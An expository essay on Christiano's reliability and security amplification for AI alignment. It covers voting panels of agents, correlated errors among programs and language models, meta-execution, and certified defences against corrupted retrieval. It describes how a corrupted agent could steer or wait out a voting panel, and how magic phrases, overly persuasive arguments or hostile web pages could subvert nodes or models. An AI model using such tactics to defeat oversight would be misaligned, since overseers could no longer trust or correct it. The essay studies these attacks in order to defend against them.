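For example, suppose 1 per cent of sound proposals contain a flaw that only C can see. A random choice between A's and B's plans would be flawed 1 per cent of the time. If C can decide between them, it can choose a flawed plan whenever there is one, which is 1.99 per cent of the time. Since 3 panels in 10,000 include a corrupted agent, this increase adds about 3 failures per million panels, a hundred times the 3 in 100 million that the simple voting formula gives.

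In this calculation, C can influence only the vote. In Christiano's procedure the agents talk before they make proposals, so a much cleverer C could also steer A and B toward proposing flawed plans. Cutting the discussion would limit that influence, but it would also take away A and B's best chance to compare reasons and find each other's errors.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models a related contest, in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones through one or more levels of oversight. It measures ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about ten times as many points as the opponent. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52 per cent of the time against a system 400 points stronger than the baseline overseer, and less often against even stronger systems. The figure doesn't apply directly to two sound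 agents outvoting a third, but it suggests that a moderate gap in ability is already a serious problem.

Balanced abilities are a fairly natural assumption for a tree of humans, because a copy of Hugh who has turned against the group still has Hugh's intelligence and knowledge. The assumption is harder to justify for trained models, because training faults might also change a model's abilities.

### Less time to think

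Ordinary triple redundancy uses three times the computing power, but each copy works as it would alone. In Christiano's panel, the agents also have to explain their proposals, criticise the others and answer criticism. An agent that spends half of an eight-hour day in discussion has only four hours left for the question itself. The panel may therefore be more reliable than any of its members and still give worse answers than one of them would have given with a full day. Christiano did not know whether the builder could make up for this loss.

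### Plans that take many steps

A single vote is enough if the panel has to answer just one question. But many tasks need a series of actions that only make sense together, and voting on each action separately can go wrong even when everyone behaves well at the start.

If three programmers, A, B and C, each have a good design for the same piece of software, and B's first module wins a vote, only B will fully understand how the remaining modules should fit with it. A and C can still vote, but they can't continue the design without B, so the panel can't recover if B fails.

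A corrupted agent can exploit this by waiting. It proposes an excellent first step, which wins as often as anyone else's, and then turns harmful once the others depend on it. On a panel with one corrupted agent, that agent would win the first vote a third of the time, which brings the overall risk back to *e*. The voters can't catch it at the start because nothing is wrong with its proposal.

Christiano answered that the agents need a shared private state. An agent's private state is everything it carries from one step to the next, such as its plan, its reasons for the plan and its intentions about later steps. The three agents must be able to build together whatever state a single agent could build alone, so that any two can carry on if the other fails. He thought a weaker version would also work, in which only two agents share the state and the third understands enough to judge between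 them if they later disagree.

In the software example, B could write a design document, and the others could question B until they understood it. But that would take still more time away from the work, and a good programmer's sense of where a project is heading may be hard to write down. The same problem arises on a smaller scale inside an HCH node. A person who divides a question into ten parts usually has some idea of how to combine the ten answers, and the other two voters need to share that idea to finish the job.

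Christiano represented this kind of memory explicitly in *alba*, a code repository for a wider scheme to train an aligned AI system. Each time an agent acts, the program returns both an action and a new version of the agent, so when we choose one agent's action, we must also decide which successor should continue. He later added the three-agent vote to the program and moved reliability amplification from his list of things that would fail to his list of things that needed improvement. The program used stand-ins for powerful AI, and he warned that the full scheme still had deal-breaking problems. The program made the procedure precise but did not test whether real agents can recognise good proposals or share a plan.

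### The race between the two amplifications

Capability amplification makes an agent more capable and less reliable, while reliability amplification does the reverse. Alternating the two helps only if a full cycle leaves the agent both more capable and more reliable.

Suppose the three-agent panel loses some capability, and that two rounds of capability amplification more than restore it. In each round a person consults ten assistants, so after two rounds the failure rate has grown by a factor of about 111, the number of nodes in a tree of depth 2. The panel then replaces a failure rate *q* with about 3*q*². Starting from *e*, one full cycle gives

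3 × (111*e*)² ≈ 37,000*e*²

An agent's failure rate after a cycle is lower than its starting rate *e* if *e* is below about one in 37,000. An agent that fails once in a million times will fail about once in 27 million times after one cycle, and the next cycle lowers the rate again. An agent that fails once in 10,000 times will fail more than three times as often after one cycle.

Christiano's argument has the same form. The number of rounds needed to recover lost capability does not depend on the failure rate *e*, so those rounds multiply *e* by a fixed number, which may be large. If reliability amplification reduces *e* to something of order *e*², it more than offsets this increase when *e* is small enough, so the cycle is almost sure to work for agents that start out reliable enough.

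He regarded the squared reduction as roughly the best case, because it requires sound agents to reach the right consensus every time. If they sometimes fail to recognise the right answer, the panel only divides the failure rate by a constant, as in the earlier table. Starting with a more reliable agent then doesn't help the panel keep up with the growth in failures. If two rounds multiply the failure rate by 111 and the panel divides it by 100, each cycle raises the rate by 11 per cent, whether it began at one in a thousand or one in a billion.

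For this case Christiano gave a condition with four quantities. One application of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by *R* and lowers capability by *D*. One application of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by *R*′ and raises capability by *D*′. Both gains are possible if

*D*′ / log *R*′ > *D* / log *R*

The left side is the capability gained for each unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability given up for each unit of reliability regained. The logarithms appear because repeated steps multiply failure rates but add to or subtract from capability.

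Christiano's inequality comes from applying capability amplification *m* times and reliability amplification *n* times. Capability rises overall if *mD*′ is greater than *nD*, and the failure rate falls if *n* log *R* is greater than *m* log *R*′. Some combination of *m* and *n* satisfies both conditions exactly when the inequality holds.

For example, the panel without self-approval whose sound members choose correctly 90 per cent of the time reduces the risk to 0.12*e*, so *R* is about 8.3. Suppose this panel lowers capability by one point on some scale, and a round of capability amplification with ten assistants raises it by three points and multiplies the failure rate by 11. In base-ten logarithms, the left side of the condition is 3/1.04, or 2.9, and the right side is 1/0.92, or 1.1, so the condition holds. One round of capability amplification followed by two of reliability amplification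 raises capability by one point and cuts the failure rate to about a sixth.

If the discussion took so long that each panel reduced capability by three points, the right side would rise to 3.3 and the condition would fail. The builder would need at least one round of capability amplification per panel to avoid losing capability, and with one round per panel the failure rate would grow by about a third each cycle.

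Nobody has a scale on which capability gains add up this neatly, and *R* may shrink as the agents take on questions they find harder to judge. Christiano called the condition quite plausible but not certain. He also noted that the human's reliability and the quality of the training method limit how low the failure rate can go. The whole procedure must also be efficient enough to use during training.

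He considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn high rewards, less vulnerable. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and a corrupted overseer gives a terrible action a reward of 1 in 1 per cent of cases, that action still earns only about 0.01 on average, and a well-trained system will avoid it. A system that imitates its overseer would copy the bad behaviour 1 per cent of the time. But reinforcement learning is never perfectly precise, so some failures would remain, and later rounds could still multiply them.

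Christiano thought training by imitation would require reliability amplification unless someone found a form of capability amplification that doesn't reduce reliability at all, which he expected to be harder. He considered capability amplification a plausible route to aligned AI if reliability amplification works, but wrote that if it doesn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to the attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

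## Why does voting fail when one input corrupts every copy?

A majority vote returns the answer most copies give to an input, so it lowers the failure rate on that input only if each copy fails less than half the time. A trick that works on 30 per cent of copies fools a panel of three 22 per cent of the time and a panel of fifteen only 5 per cent of the time. If a trick works on more than half of the copies, voting makes failure more likely. A trick that works on 70 per cent of copies fools a panel of three 78 per cent of the time and a panel of fifteen 95 per cent of the time.

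### A mixture of ordinary and bad inputs

Suppose a node fails with probability 0.001 on 99.9 per cent of inputs and with probability 0.9 on the other 0.1 per cent. Its average failure rate is

0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0019

A tester who knew only this average, and assumed that copies fail independently, would expect far too much from voting.

| Copies voting | Failure on an ordinary input | Failure on a bad input | Actual average | Average the tester expects |
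|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 527 | 1 in 527 |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 97.2% | 1 in 1,026 | 1 in 93,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 99.1% | 1 in 1,009 | 1 in 15 million |
| 9 | 1 in 8 trillion | 99.9% | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 320 billion |

Three copies lower the average failure rate from 0.0019 to 0.000975 by removing nearly all the failures on ordinary inputs. Adding more copies raises the rate slightly, back toward 0.001, the share of bad inputs, because a large panel fails on every one of them.

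If the 11,111 questions in the earlier tree came from this mixture, about 11 would be bad, and voting would fail on almost all of those. To keep the chance of even one bad question below 1 per cent, fewer than about one input in a million could be bad.

An adversary who sends only bad inputs succeeds 97.2 per cent of the time against a panel of three, up from 90 per cent against a single node. Because bad inputs are rare, the adversary has to search longer to find one, but can then reuse it.

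In Christiano's example, a clever argument turns all ten copies of him against the group, which is close to the extreme case where every copy fails. Discussion doesn't help either, because there may be no uncorrupted copy left to object to a bad proposal.

### Why the average misleads

Write *q*(*x*) for the chance that a copy fails on input *x*. Two copies that work separately both fail on that input with probability *q*(*x*)². Over all inputs, their chance of failing together is the average of these squares, which equals

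(average of *q*)² + variance of *q*

The tester's calculation leaves out the variance in failure rate across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally likely to make a copy fail. In the mixture, two copies fail together about 225 times as often as the tester would expect. If one copy fails, a second copy given the same input fails 43 per cent of the time.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a theory of redundant software around a function of this kind, the intensity of coincident errors. It describes how prone programmers are to faults that make their programs fail together. They also derived a condition under which several versions of a program are better than one.

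Condorcet's jury theorem does not rule this problem out, even though the node in the mixture is right 99.8 per cent of the time, because common causes can make voters' errors coincide without any communication. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) give the example of a government that polls economists about a coming recession and forbids them to talk to one another. Their errors still coincide because they read the same misleading statistics and use the same faulty theories, and even bad weather could give all of them headaches.

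In one of their examples, half the problems are easy, and each voter gets those right 99 per cent of the time. The other half are hard, and each voter gets those right 49 per cent of the time. One voter is right 74 per cent of the time overall, but the accuracy of a majority vote falls toward 50 per cent in a very large group, because the majority gets the hard problems wrong. In the theorem they proposed to replace Condorcet's, a large group's accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy for its members, not 100 per cent.

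Their theorem also gives a condition under which extra voters do no harm. For any margin, problems on which voters beat a coin toss by that margin must be at least as common as problems on which they fall short by it. The mixture breaks this condition, which is why five copies did worse than three. Copies are right only 10 per cent of the time on bad inputs, and there are no inputs on which they are right 90 per cent of the time to balance those.

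According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), independence and competence conflict in nearly all realistic cases. Votes become independent only when we hold fixed everything the voters have in common, but some of those shared circumstances will be misleading, and most voters will then be wrong. For copies of one person, the most obvious thing to hold fixed is the input. Given a bad input, the copies may fail independently of one another and still each have a 0.9 probability of failing.

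Training the human can still help. Dietrich and Spiekermann concluded that education and deliberation can greatly improve a group's accuracy by turning hard problems into easy ones. If a warning about a known trick lowers its success rate against a single copy from 60 to 40 per cent, the chance that a panel of 101 copies loses the vote falls from about 98 per cent to about 2 per cent. But somebody has to know about the trick beforehand, and the adversary can look for another.

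### Can a failure be independent of the input?

The first comment under Christiano's post on reliability amplification questioned whether purely random corruption makes sense. The commenter accepted that questions on which failure is likely belong to security amplification. But they expected corruption to be a response to some particular input, and asked where a failure that doesn't depend on the input could come from.

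One possible source is the person's condition. Mood, health and passing thoughts vary from day to day for reasons unrelated to the work, and Christiano's urge to watch the world burn is a failure of this kind. But this answer requires the copies to differ in some way. If HCH consisted of exact copies of Hugh in the same state, and their minds worked deterministically, three copies given the same question would return the same answer and the vote would achieve nothing. Another commenter made this point, saying that three identical agents can't be usefully combined. For voting to work, a builder would have to use Hugh as he was on three different days, or add some other source of variation.

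Training is another candidate, since a training run might, with some small probability, produce a model that has bad motives regardless of the input. But that failure would affect every run of the model. To get the separate draws that Christiano's definition requires, the builder would have to train three models separately, and their training runs would have to go wrong independently.

The commenter also suggested, as a possible answer, that the process might start with an agent that reads only very small inputs, so that nothing it reads can corrupt it. But the commenter then asked why such an agent would have any chance of failing. This question seems to overlook random failures. A person could resist every short message anyone might send and still do something terrible on one day in a million. Removing every attack would leave these random failures in place, and repetition is well suited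 to handling them.

The commenter also wondered whether reliability amplification would be unnecessary if training could guarantee good behaviour in the worst case. A perfect guarantee would make it unnecessary. An imperfect one probably wouldn't, because testing is much worse at finding rare random failures than inputs that corrupt most copies. Testers will notice an input that corrupts 90 per cent of copies almost as soon as they try it, but a random failure that occurs in one run in a million has only an even chance of appearing in about 700,000 runs. Testers can therefore remove the bad inputs they think of, and voting can deal with random failures too rare for them to see, but neither method covers bad inputs that nobody thinks to try.

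Christiano's definition is therefore consistent, but it describes only part of what goes wrong. In the million-step puzzle, the same model answered every question, and the wrong votes clustered on particular moves. Much older evidence shows clustering among voters who are not copies.

### Programs by different people

Engineers have long hoped to avoid shared faults through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the output is chosen by vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

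Knight and Leveson's programmers were 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

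Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when we would expect about 126 such cases if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written at different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have coincided about twice, but they coincided 325 times.

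Some of the shared faults came from gaps in mathematical understanding. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle they form, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing catches the unusual mistakes and misses the common ones.

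Voting would still have helped. From their counts, a program chosen at random failed about 700 times in a million. In a trio chosen at random, two or more programs failed together about 37 times in a million, so voting would have cut failures by a factor of roughly 19. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million. *Reasoning about the Reliability*, a later analysis of safety systems with two separate channels, similarly concludes that engineers can't simply multiply the channels' failure rates together, but that diversity may still bring considerable benefits on average.

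The experiment used small programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other software. The inputs were also random, whereas an adversary who knew the programs would have chosen inputs on which many of them failed.

Disagreement between copies can also reveal a failure. Knight and Leveson described a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs gave different results. In the mixture, all ten copies would fail on a bad input only 35 per cent of the time. In almost all the other cases, some copies would fail and others wouldn't, so a rule that stops the work at any disagreement would catch the bad input about 65 per cent of the time. But the rule would also stop about 110 ordinary questions in the 11,111-node tree, and it would never catch an argument that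 persuades every copy.

Language models have revived N-version programming. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, reports that people have begun to generate many versions of a program now that models make each one easy to produce. Whether those versions fail on different inputs depends on the models that write them.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

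*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. In a second set, covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

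These figures cover only the cases where two models both fail on the same question, not how often that happens. Wrong votes are much more dangerous when they match than when they differ. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on their errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Replacing weak voters with better ones may therefore reduce errors overall but leave less protection from the errors that remain.

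The same correlation affects models that check other models' work. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers. This gave too much credit to models less accurate than the grading model, because errors they shared with it counted as correct. The checkers in Watts and Sokol's scheme could fail in the same way.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), an earlier comparison of 37 models, found 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that every model got wrong. If the models had failed independently, even with a 50 per cent error rate, the chance of all 37 failing on a given question would have been less than one in 100 billion. On some of the 160 questions, all the models chose the same one of nine wrong answers. Some of the official answers may be mistaken, which would make the models look worse than they are.

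Newer models from several companies show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 per cent.

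For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. On about 43 questions, at least one correct model was outvoted. Weak models account for part of the shortfall, since the worst scored only 57.7 per cent, and a panel of the strongest few might have done better. But a builder who can't check the answers has no direct way to tell which dissenting model is right.

### A tree of different people

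HCH lacks even this limited diversity because its nodes are, by definition, copies of one person. They share the same memory, education and weak spots, so an argument that corrupts one copy of Hugh will corrupt any other copy that reads it.

A group of different people could do much better if they had different bad inputs. Suppose three people each have the failure rates in the mixture, but no input is bad for more than one of them. A vote among the three then fails about once in 119,000 times, compared with once in 1,026 for three copies of the same person. If just a tenth of each person's bad inputs are bad for all three, the rate rises to about once in 9,500, and nearly all the failures come from the shared inputs.

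Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model and gives a reason to choose the members deliberately. If voters A and B have different failure rates *q*A(*x*) and *q*B(*x*), the chance that both fail is the product of their averages plus the covariance of the two rates. For copies of one person, this covariance is the variance, so it can't be negative. It can be negative for different people if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller showed that using different methods to develop the software versions reduces the chance of several failing together. A suspicious lawyer might therefore be a more useful second voter for Hugh than another engineer who thinks like him.

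Voting fails against an adversary who can find one input that works on most of the group. Some threats would frighten almost anyone, and the students' geometry mistakes suggest that people also share intellectual blind spots. An adversary could also win a majority on a panel of three by putting two arguments in one text, one aimed at Hugh and the other at the lawyer, so no single argument has to work on both.

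Using different people also has drawbacks. A mixed tree would define what some group would conclude, not what Hugh would, and someone would have to choose the group's members and decide what happens when they disagree about values. Voting also gets harder, because people with different training and priorities will probably recognise one another's good proposals less often than copies of one person would. Giving each question to a random member without a vote doesn't improve the average failure rate.

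Distillation could then undo much of the benefit. If a builder trains three models to imitate three different people but starts each from the same general-purpose language model, all three could inherit that model's weaknesses. Starting from different companies' models would help somewhat, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the errors would still overlap.

An easier compromise is to keep Hugh but brief each copy differently. One copy could answer normally, while another was warned that the text may be manipulative and a third was told to look for reasons to refuse. Knight and Leveson doubted that chance alone would produce enough diversity, and pointed to hardware designers, who identify common failures and change their designs to avoid them. Different briefings would follow that advice, but every copy would still read the whole argument. The builder could instead give each copy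 a different piece of the argument.

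## Can splitting up the input make an attack harder to find?

Christiano's October 2016 proposal for security amplification centers on giving each node only a piece of the text. The builder starts with an agent that responds in about a second and has a day to combine copies of it into a significantly more secure agent. Christiano measured security by how hard it is to find an input on which the agent behaves badly, which roughly means that it doesn't even approximately do what its users want.

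Bad inputs can be rare and still easy to find. Suppose a node obeys any message that begins "Your employer needs you to". Almost no random string begins that way, so a tester who typed at random would almost certainly miss the weakness, but an adversary might try the phrase early on. Christiano therefore preferred to ask how hard bad inputs are to find rather than how common they are.

Christiano wanted every round of security amplification to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack. Suppose an adversary needs a week to find an attack on the original agent. If each round doubles that time, twenty rounds raise it to about 20,000 years, compared with 21 weeks if each round only adds a week. Difficulty has no single scale, since one adversary may be good at threats and another at clever arguments. He therefore asked only that some reasonable measure of it rise steeply.

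A tree with many rounds of protection would soon take too much computation to run, so he planned to alternate security amplification with distillation. Each new model should then have fewer of the human's weaknesses than the last, even if it is no more capable.

This can remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, and training may add others. A model that imitates a secure group perfectly on millions of ordinary texts may still misbehave on a strange string of symbols that never came up in training. Some models may also be unable to represent fully secure behavior, however long they train. Christiano left both problems to other methods.

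Christiano would have been content if the system could resist adversaries no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce, because a much smarter one could always get in somehow, perhaps by breaking the system's physical security. Wei Dai, who questioned many of Christiano's proposals online, doubted that testers could achieve even this by finding and fixing weaknesses, because an adversary slightly smarter than the testers would find the ones they had missed. Security amplification therefore has to protect nodes from weaknesses nobody has discovered.

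### Reading a sentence without seeing it

Christiano's method for splitting up the input is meta-execution, in which no node reads the whole input or follows the whole line of reasoning. Nodes work with messages made of text and pointers. A pointer is a label, such as [w], that stands for another message or for a copy of the agent. A node can open a pointer to see its contents, or leave it closed and use the label in a question to another copy of the agent.

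Take the sentence "Alice is not playing solitaire". The top node receives the question "What does the sentence with word list [s] mean?" and leaves [s] closed. Five copies each open one word, and they can answer questions about it without repeating it. Other nodes then build up the meaning:

| What the node reads | What it returns |
|---|---|
| [4] means taking part in something, and [5] names a game | [w]: the action of taking part in [5] |
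| [2] places an action in the present, and [w] is an action | [z]: is currently performing [w] |
| [3] denies what follows it, and [z] is a property | [y]: does not have property [z] |
| [1] names a person, and [y] is a property | The claim that [1] has property [y] |

If the user wants to know whether Alice is free to take a call, the top node can ask whether [y] makes that more likely. That question leads to others, such as whether [w] takes up a person's attention, and eventually to the copy that saw the name of the game. Christiano sketched a similar chain of nested messages.

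Pointers can take other forms. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide reasoning into small tasks, gives the example of a book page with arrows to the previous and next pages. Christiano and Ought both preferred messages that never change once written. A node's only job is then to return the most helpful reply to whoever asked. It can also do less harm, because it cannot alter a message that nodes elsewhere in the tree are using.

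Longer sentences take much more work. Dai asked Christiano to break down a sentence about unruly pupils who could not stay seated for more than a few seconds. Dai chose it for its subtle ambiguity. Christiano proposed trying every way of cutting the sentence in two, asking for the plausible meanings of each part, and then asking which pairs of meanings fit together. Each part goes through the same process. The sentence has 20 words, so there are 19 places to make the first cut. If the nodes repeat the procedure from scratch every time, the number of phrases they must interpret triples with each extra word and reaches 3^19, or about 1.2 billion, for this sentence.

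Most of that work is repetition, because the sentence contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words. If the nodes store and reuse their answers, they need to interpret each run only once and consider 1,330 ways of joining two neighbouring runs. But a mistake about one phrase then affects every reading that includes the phrase, just as a wrong sub-answer affected all the voters who shared it. Christiano's sketch found one of the sentence's two meanings, and he said finding the other would take a much deeper tree.

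Splitting up the input could improve security because the attacker writes the original text, while most nodes read messages written by other nodes. The nodes writing these messages try to avoid creating anything that a copy of themselves would handle badly, so an attacker who wants to corrupt a node in the middle of the tree must get past their precautions. Christiano considered three kinds of attack to see whether this would make the attacker's job harder.

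### A magic phrase

Suppose that a node fails whenever it sees the words "not playing solitaire", and doesn't know in advance that the phrase is dangerous. Christiano made the problem harder by supposing that the node fails if it merely thinks of the phrase. A node that read the text letter by letter might then fail at "not playing so", because it would guess the rest.

In the table above, no node reads the three words together. But a node could still put the phrase together itself while thinking about [y], so Christiano suggested that nodes should vary their wording at random. If a node expresses an idea in three words and picks each at random from four equally good options, it will produce a particular wording one time in 64.

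Random wording makes an attack much more like a random failure, which voting can reduce. Three copies that read the magic phrase directly would all fail, but if each instead had a separate 1 in 64 chance of thinking of it, they would lose the vote only about once in 1,400 times. An attacker could still write a long text that raises the idea in 1,000 different questions, and three voters per question would then lose at least one vote about half the time. Seven voters per question would cut that risk to about 0.2 per cent.

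Varied wording makes votes harder to count, since a program cannot easily match two answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently. The nodes could vary their wording while they work but give their final answers in a fixed form. Christiano's design allows for this, because a program can read the output through a series of yes-or-no questions.

The defence works only if the phrase is unusual and the nodes can express the idea in other ways. They have few other ways to describe a text about someone who refuses to start a card game for one person. If a node failed at a phrase as common as "one more", Christiano thought it would be fair to give up, because the original agent would not be secure enough to build on.

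He also proposed a way to reduce the work of reading everything word by word. In one round, the nodes can divide a thousand-word message into sentences and read each sentence whole. Distillation then compresses that work into a single fast model, and a later round can make reading sentences safer by dividing them into words.

### An argument that is too convincing

An argument from a very capable system might persuade people of something false however it is worded, unlike a magic phrase, which does its harm through particular words. At some point a node has to decide whether the argument is any good.

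Meta-execution would divide up that decision as well. For example, the tree might evaluate the argument that every system that passed the audit is safe, this system passed the audit, and so this system is safe. One node could correctly judge the form "every [a] is [b], [c] is [a], so [c] is [b]" valid without knowing what the labels stand for. Other nodes would check whether the system passed and whether the audit was sound.

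But suppose the auditors tested only for electrical safety, while the conclusion is about whether the system will harm its users. The word "safe" then changes meaning partway through the argument. If an earlier node replaced both uses with the label [b], the node that checks the argument's form can't detect the change. To catch it, some node has to compare the two uses, with enough of the surrounding text to know what each one means. Splitting up the input can therefore hide a flaw that shows only when two pieces are compared, even if every piece is read carefully.

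Christiano hoped that people could evaluate arguments abstractly, in ways more accurate than their immediate reactions. He considered an evaluation wrong if the person, after fully understanding how they had reached it, would not think the argument should have persuaded them. A node could apply this test by reviewing a record of the evaluation with the contents replaced by labels.

A small step in the record may still be unreasonably convincing, in which case another round can break it down further. An attacker might also find an argument that misleads the node, the node that reviews the evaluation, the node that reviews that review, and so on without end. Christiano called this a fixed point. No number of rounds would remove it, so finding an attack could never become harder than finding the fixed point. If an adversary can find a fixed point in ten years, and other attacks take one week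 to find at first and twice as long after each round, further rounds stop helping after about nine.

Christiano did not know what to make of this possibility. He found it very hard to think of a plainly wrong argument with this property, and an argument that survives every level of review may simply be convincing for reasons the person accepts. But a person can accept a bad reason at every level. For example, someone who believes that a number is due because it has not come up for a long time would accept an argument built on that belief. They would also accept its abstract form, "[x] has not happened for a long time, so [x] is now more likely", and approve of having used it. A node that knows some probability theory would notice this mistake, but an adversary much cleverer than Hugh could look for mistakes that no human has noticed yet.

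### An intuition that will not break down

Some judgments may not break down into smaller parts. Christiano imagined questions that take about twenty seconds to ask and that a person can answer immediately but can't explain any further. Most of these answers may be reliable while a few are terrible. His example of a terrible one was a person panicking and responding irrationally to a thought experiment about simulations and torture. An adversary could arrange a problem so that the whole result depends on one of the terrible answers.

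Other nodes can still test the reaction by asking the same question many times with the details changed and comparing the answers. They can also examine the question in abstract form for signs that intuition will be unreliable. Changing the details will expose a reaction that depends on a particular name or number. But if the central idea causes the panic, every version of the question will cause it, and the nodes answering them will fail together, like copies that all read the same bad input.

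Christiano also suggested treating an intuition as one piece of evidence among others. Suppose someone strongly feels that something is urgent in 90 per cent of urgent cases and 30 per cent of non-urgent ones. The feeling then triples the odds of urgency, so odds of 1 to 1,000 rise only to 3 to 1,000. But these percentages describe ordinary cases. An adversary who can produce the feeling at will makes it equally common in urgent and non-urgent cases, so it is no longer evidence of urgency.

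If an intuition passed all these tests, Christiano was no longer sure that it should count as a weakness, though he added that it was not obvious anyone should be comfortable with this. His doubt makes sense for moral intuitions, because it is hard to say what makes a considered moral judgment wrong. It is less convincing for threats, because a threat that makes Hugh sabotage the group's work is an attack no matter how many versions of it have the same effect.

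### Why meta-execution is not enough

Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear that meta-execution could not work on its own. He did not give a reason in the note, but a likely one appears in *universality and security amplification*, where he accepted that some human abilities cannot be divided into pieces.

Dai gave the example of a person who has learned French from thousands of sentences and can translate a new one but may not be able to explain how. The person can use this knowledge only when reading the whole sentence, so if each node sees one word or a short phrase, much of the knowledge goes unused and the translation gets worse.

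In an exchange with Dai, Christiano suggested that nodes could translate by working out the meaning of the source text and expressing it in the other language. Dai replied that this requires an explicit understanding of linguistics, which was harder for a model to learn than translation. A model could already learn to translate from examples, but as far as he knew, none could rebuild the skill from linguistic principles. Christiano agreed that amplification faces this restriction in general, because a group may need to learn a harder skill before it can perform an easier one.

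*Universality and security amplification* proposes to keep splitting tasks and accept the loss of some skills. The group would have to recover those skills from outside, starting with something as crude as a dictionary. The hoped-for benefit is that every question would break down into simpler ones until none was complex enough to contain an attack.

To make "simpler" precise, he imagined picking questions at random in ways that a person with no bad intentions might use. Half the time, the person picks a random question and then takes one of the sub-questions that come up in answering it. If this process produces a question *Q* with probability *µ*(*Q*), the complexity of the question is

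*k*(*Q*) = −log *µ*(*Q*)

With logarithms in base two, a question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of ten bits.

Suppose that *M* different questions, each with probability *m*, all lead to the same sub-question, and that each breaks into *N* parts. The half of the draws that go through a larger question then produce the sub-question with probability at least *Mm*/(2*N*). If *M* is greater than 2*N*, this is greater than *m*, so the sub-question is simpler than any of the questions it came from. For a node that consults ten copies, more than 20 different questions must be able to lead to the same sub-question.

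Pointers make this easier. The sub-question "When did [a] happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu or thousands of other subjects. But a sub-question that repeats an attacker's peculiar wording may have only one possible source, and then the calculation doesn't guarantee that it is simpler. Christiano was certain that this was not the right definition of complexity. His argument also needs the simplest questions to be safe, which depends on what each node is allowed to read.

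Splitting up the input can make some attacks harder to notice. One critic argued that nodes with less information will be worse at detecting malicious inputs. For example, if a threat is spread over three innocent-looking sentences, three nodes that each see one sentence might all report that nothing is wrong, even though the threat would be obvious to anyone who read the sentences together.

### When splitting provably helps

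Splitting makes much more sense when most of the pieces come from honest sources. Suppose a language model looks up the year a bridge opened and finds ten web pages, one of them written by an attacker. If the model reads all ten together, the attacker's page may determine its answer. Having several copies of the model vote does not help, because every copy reads that page.

A builder can instead give each of ten copies one page and have a program count the years they report. If six of the nine honest pages lead to the right year, two lead to the same wrong year, and one doesn't include the year, the hostile page can add one vote for the wrong year, which still loses six to three.

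More generally, let *R* be the number of votes for the right answer from honest pages, and *W* the number for the most popular wrong answer. An attacker with *m* pages can add at most *m* votes to that wrong answer and cannot remove any honest votes. The right answer therefore wins whenever

*R* > *W* + *m*

In the example, an attacker would need to add four pages to the nine honest ones to force a tie. If the search always returns ten pages, each hostile page also replaces an honest one, which may remove a vote for the right answer. The right answer's lead among the original ten pages then has to be greater than 2*m*.

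In this scheme, a hostile page may completely corrupt the copy that reads it, but that copy still has only one vote. So unlike the voting schemes discussed so far, this one does not require the node to behave well on every input, or even most copies to survive a given attack. It does require that the program count the votes correctly and that no other copy read what the corrupted one wrote.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced this defence for language models in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, calling it isolate-then-aggregate. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers using passages found by a search.) Models often answer in sentences, which a program cannot simply tally. One of their methods therefore collects keywords from the separate answers, discards those that appear too rarely, and has a model write the final answer from the rest. For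 some questions, they proved that the final answer would stay accurate whatever an attacker put in a small number of passages.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen and colleagues, 2025) builds on this approach by looking for a large set of documents that do not contradict one another, favouring those that the search ranks as more reliable. This helps when there are a few trustworthy pages and many doubtful ones, but it requires a dependable way to recognise contradictions.

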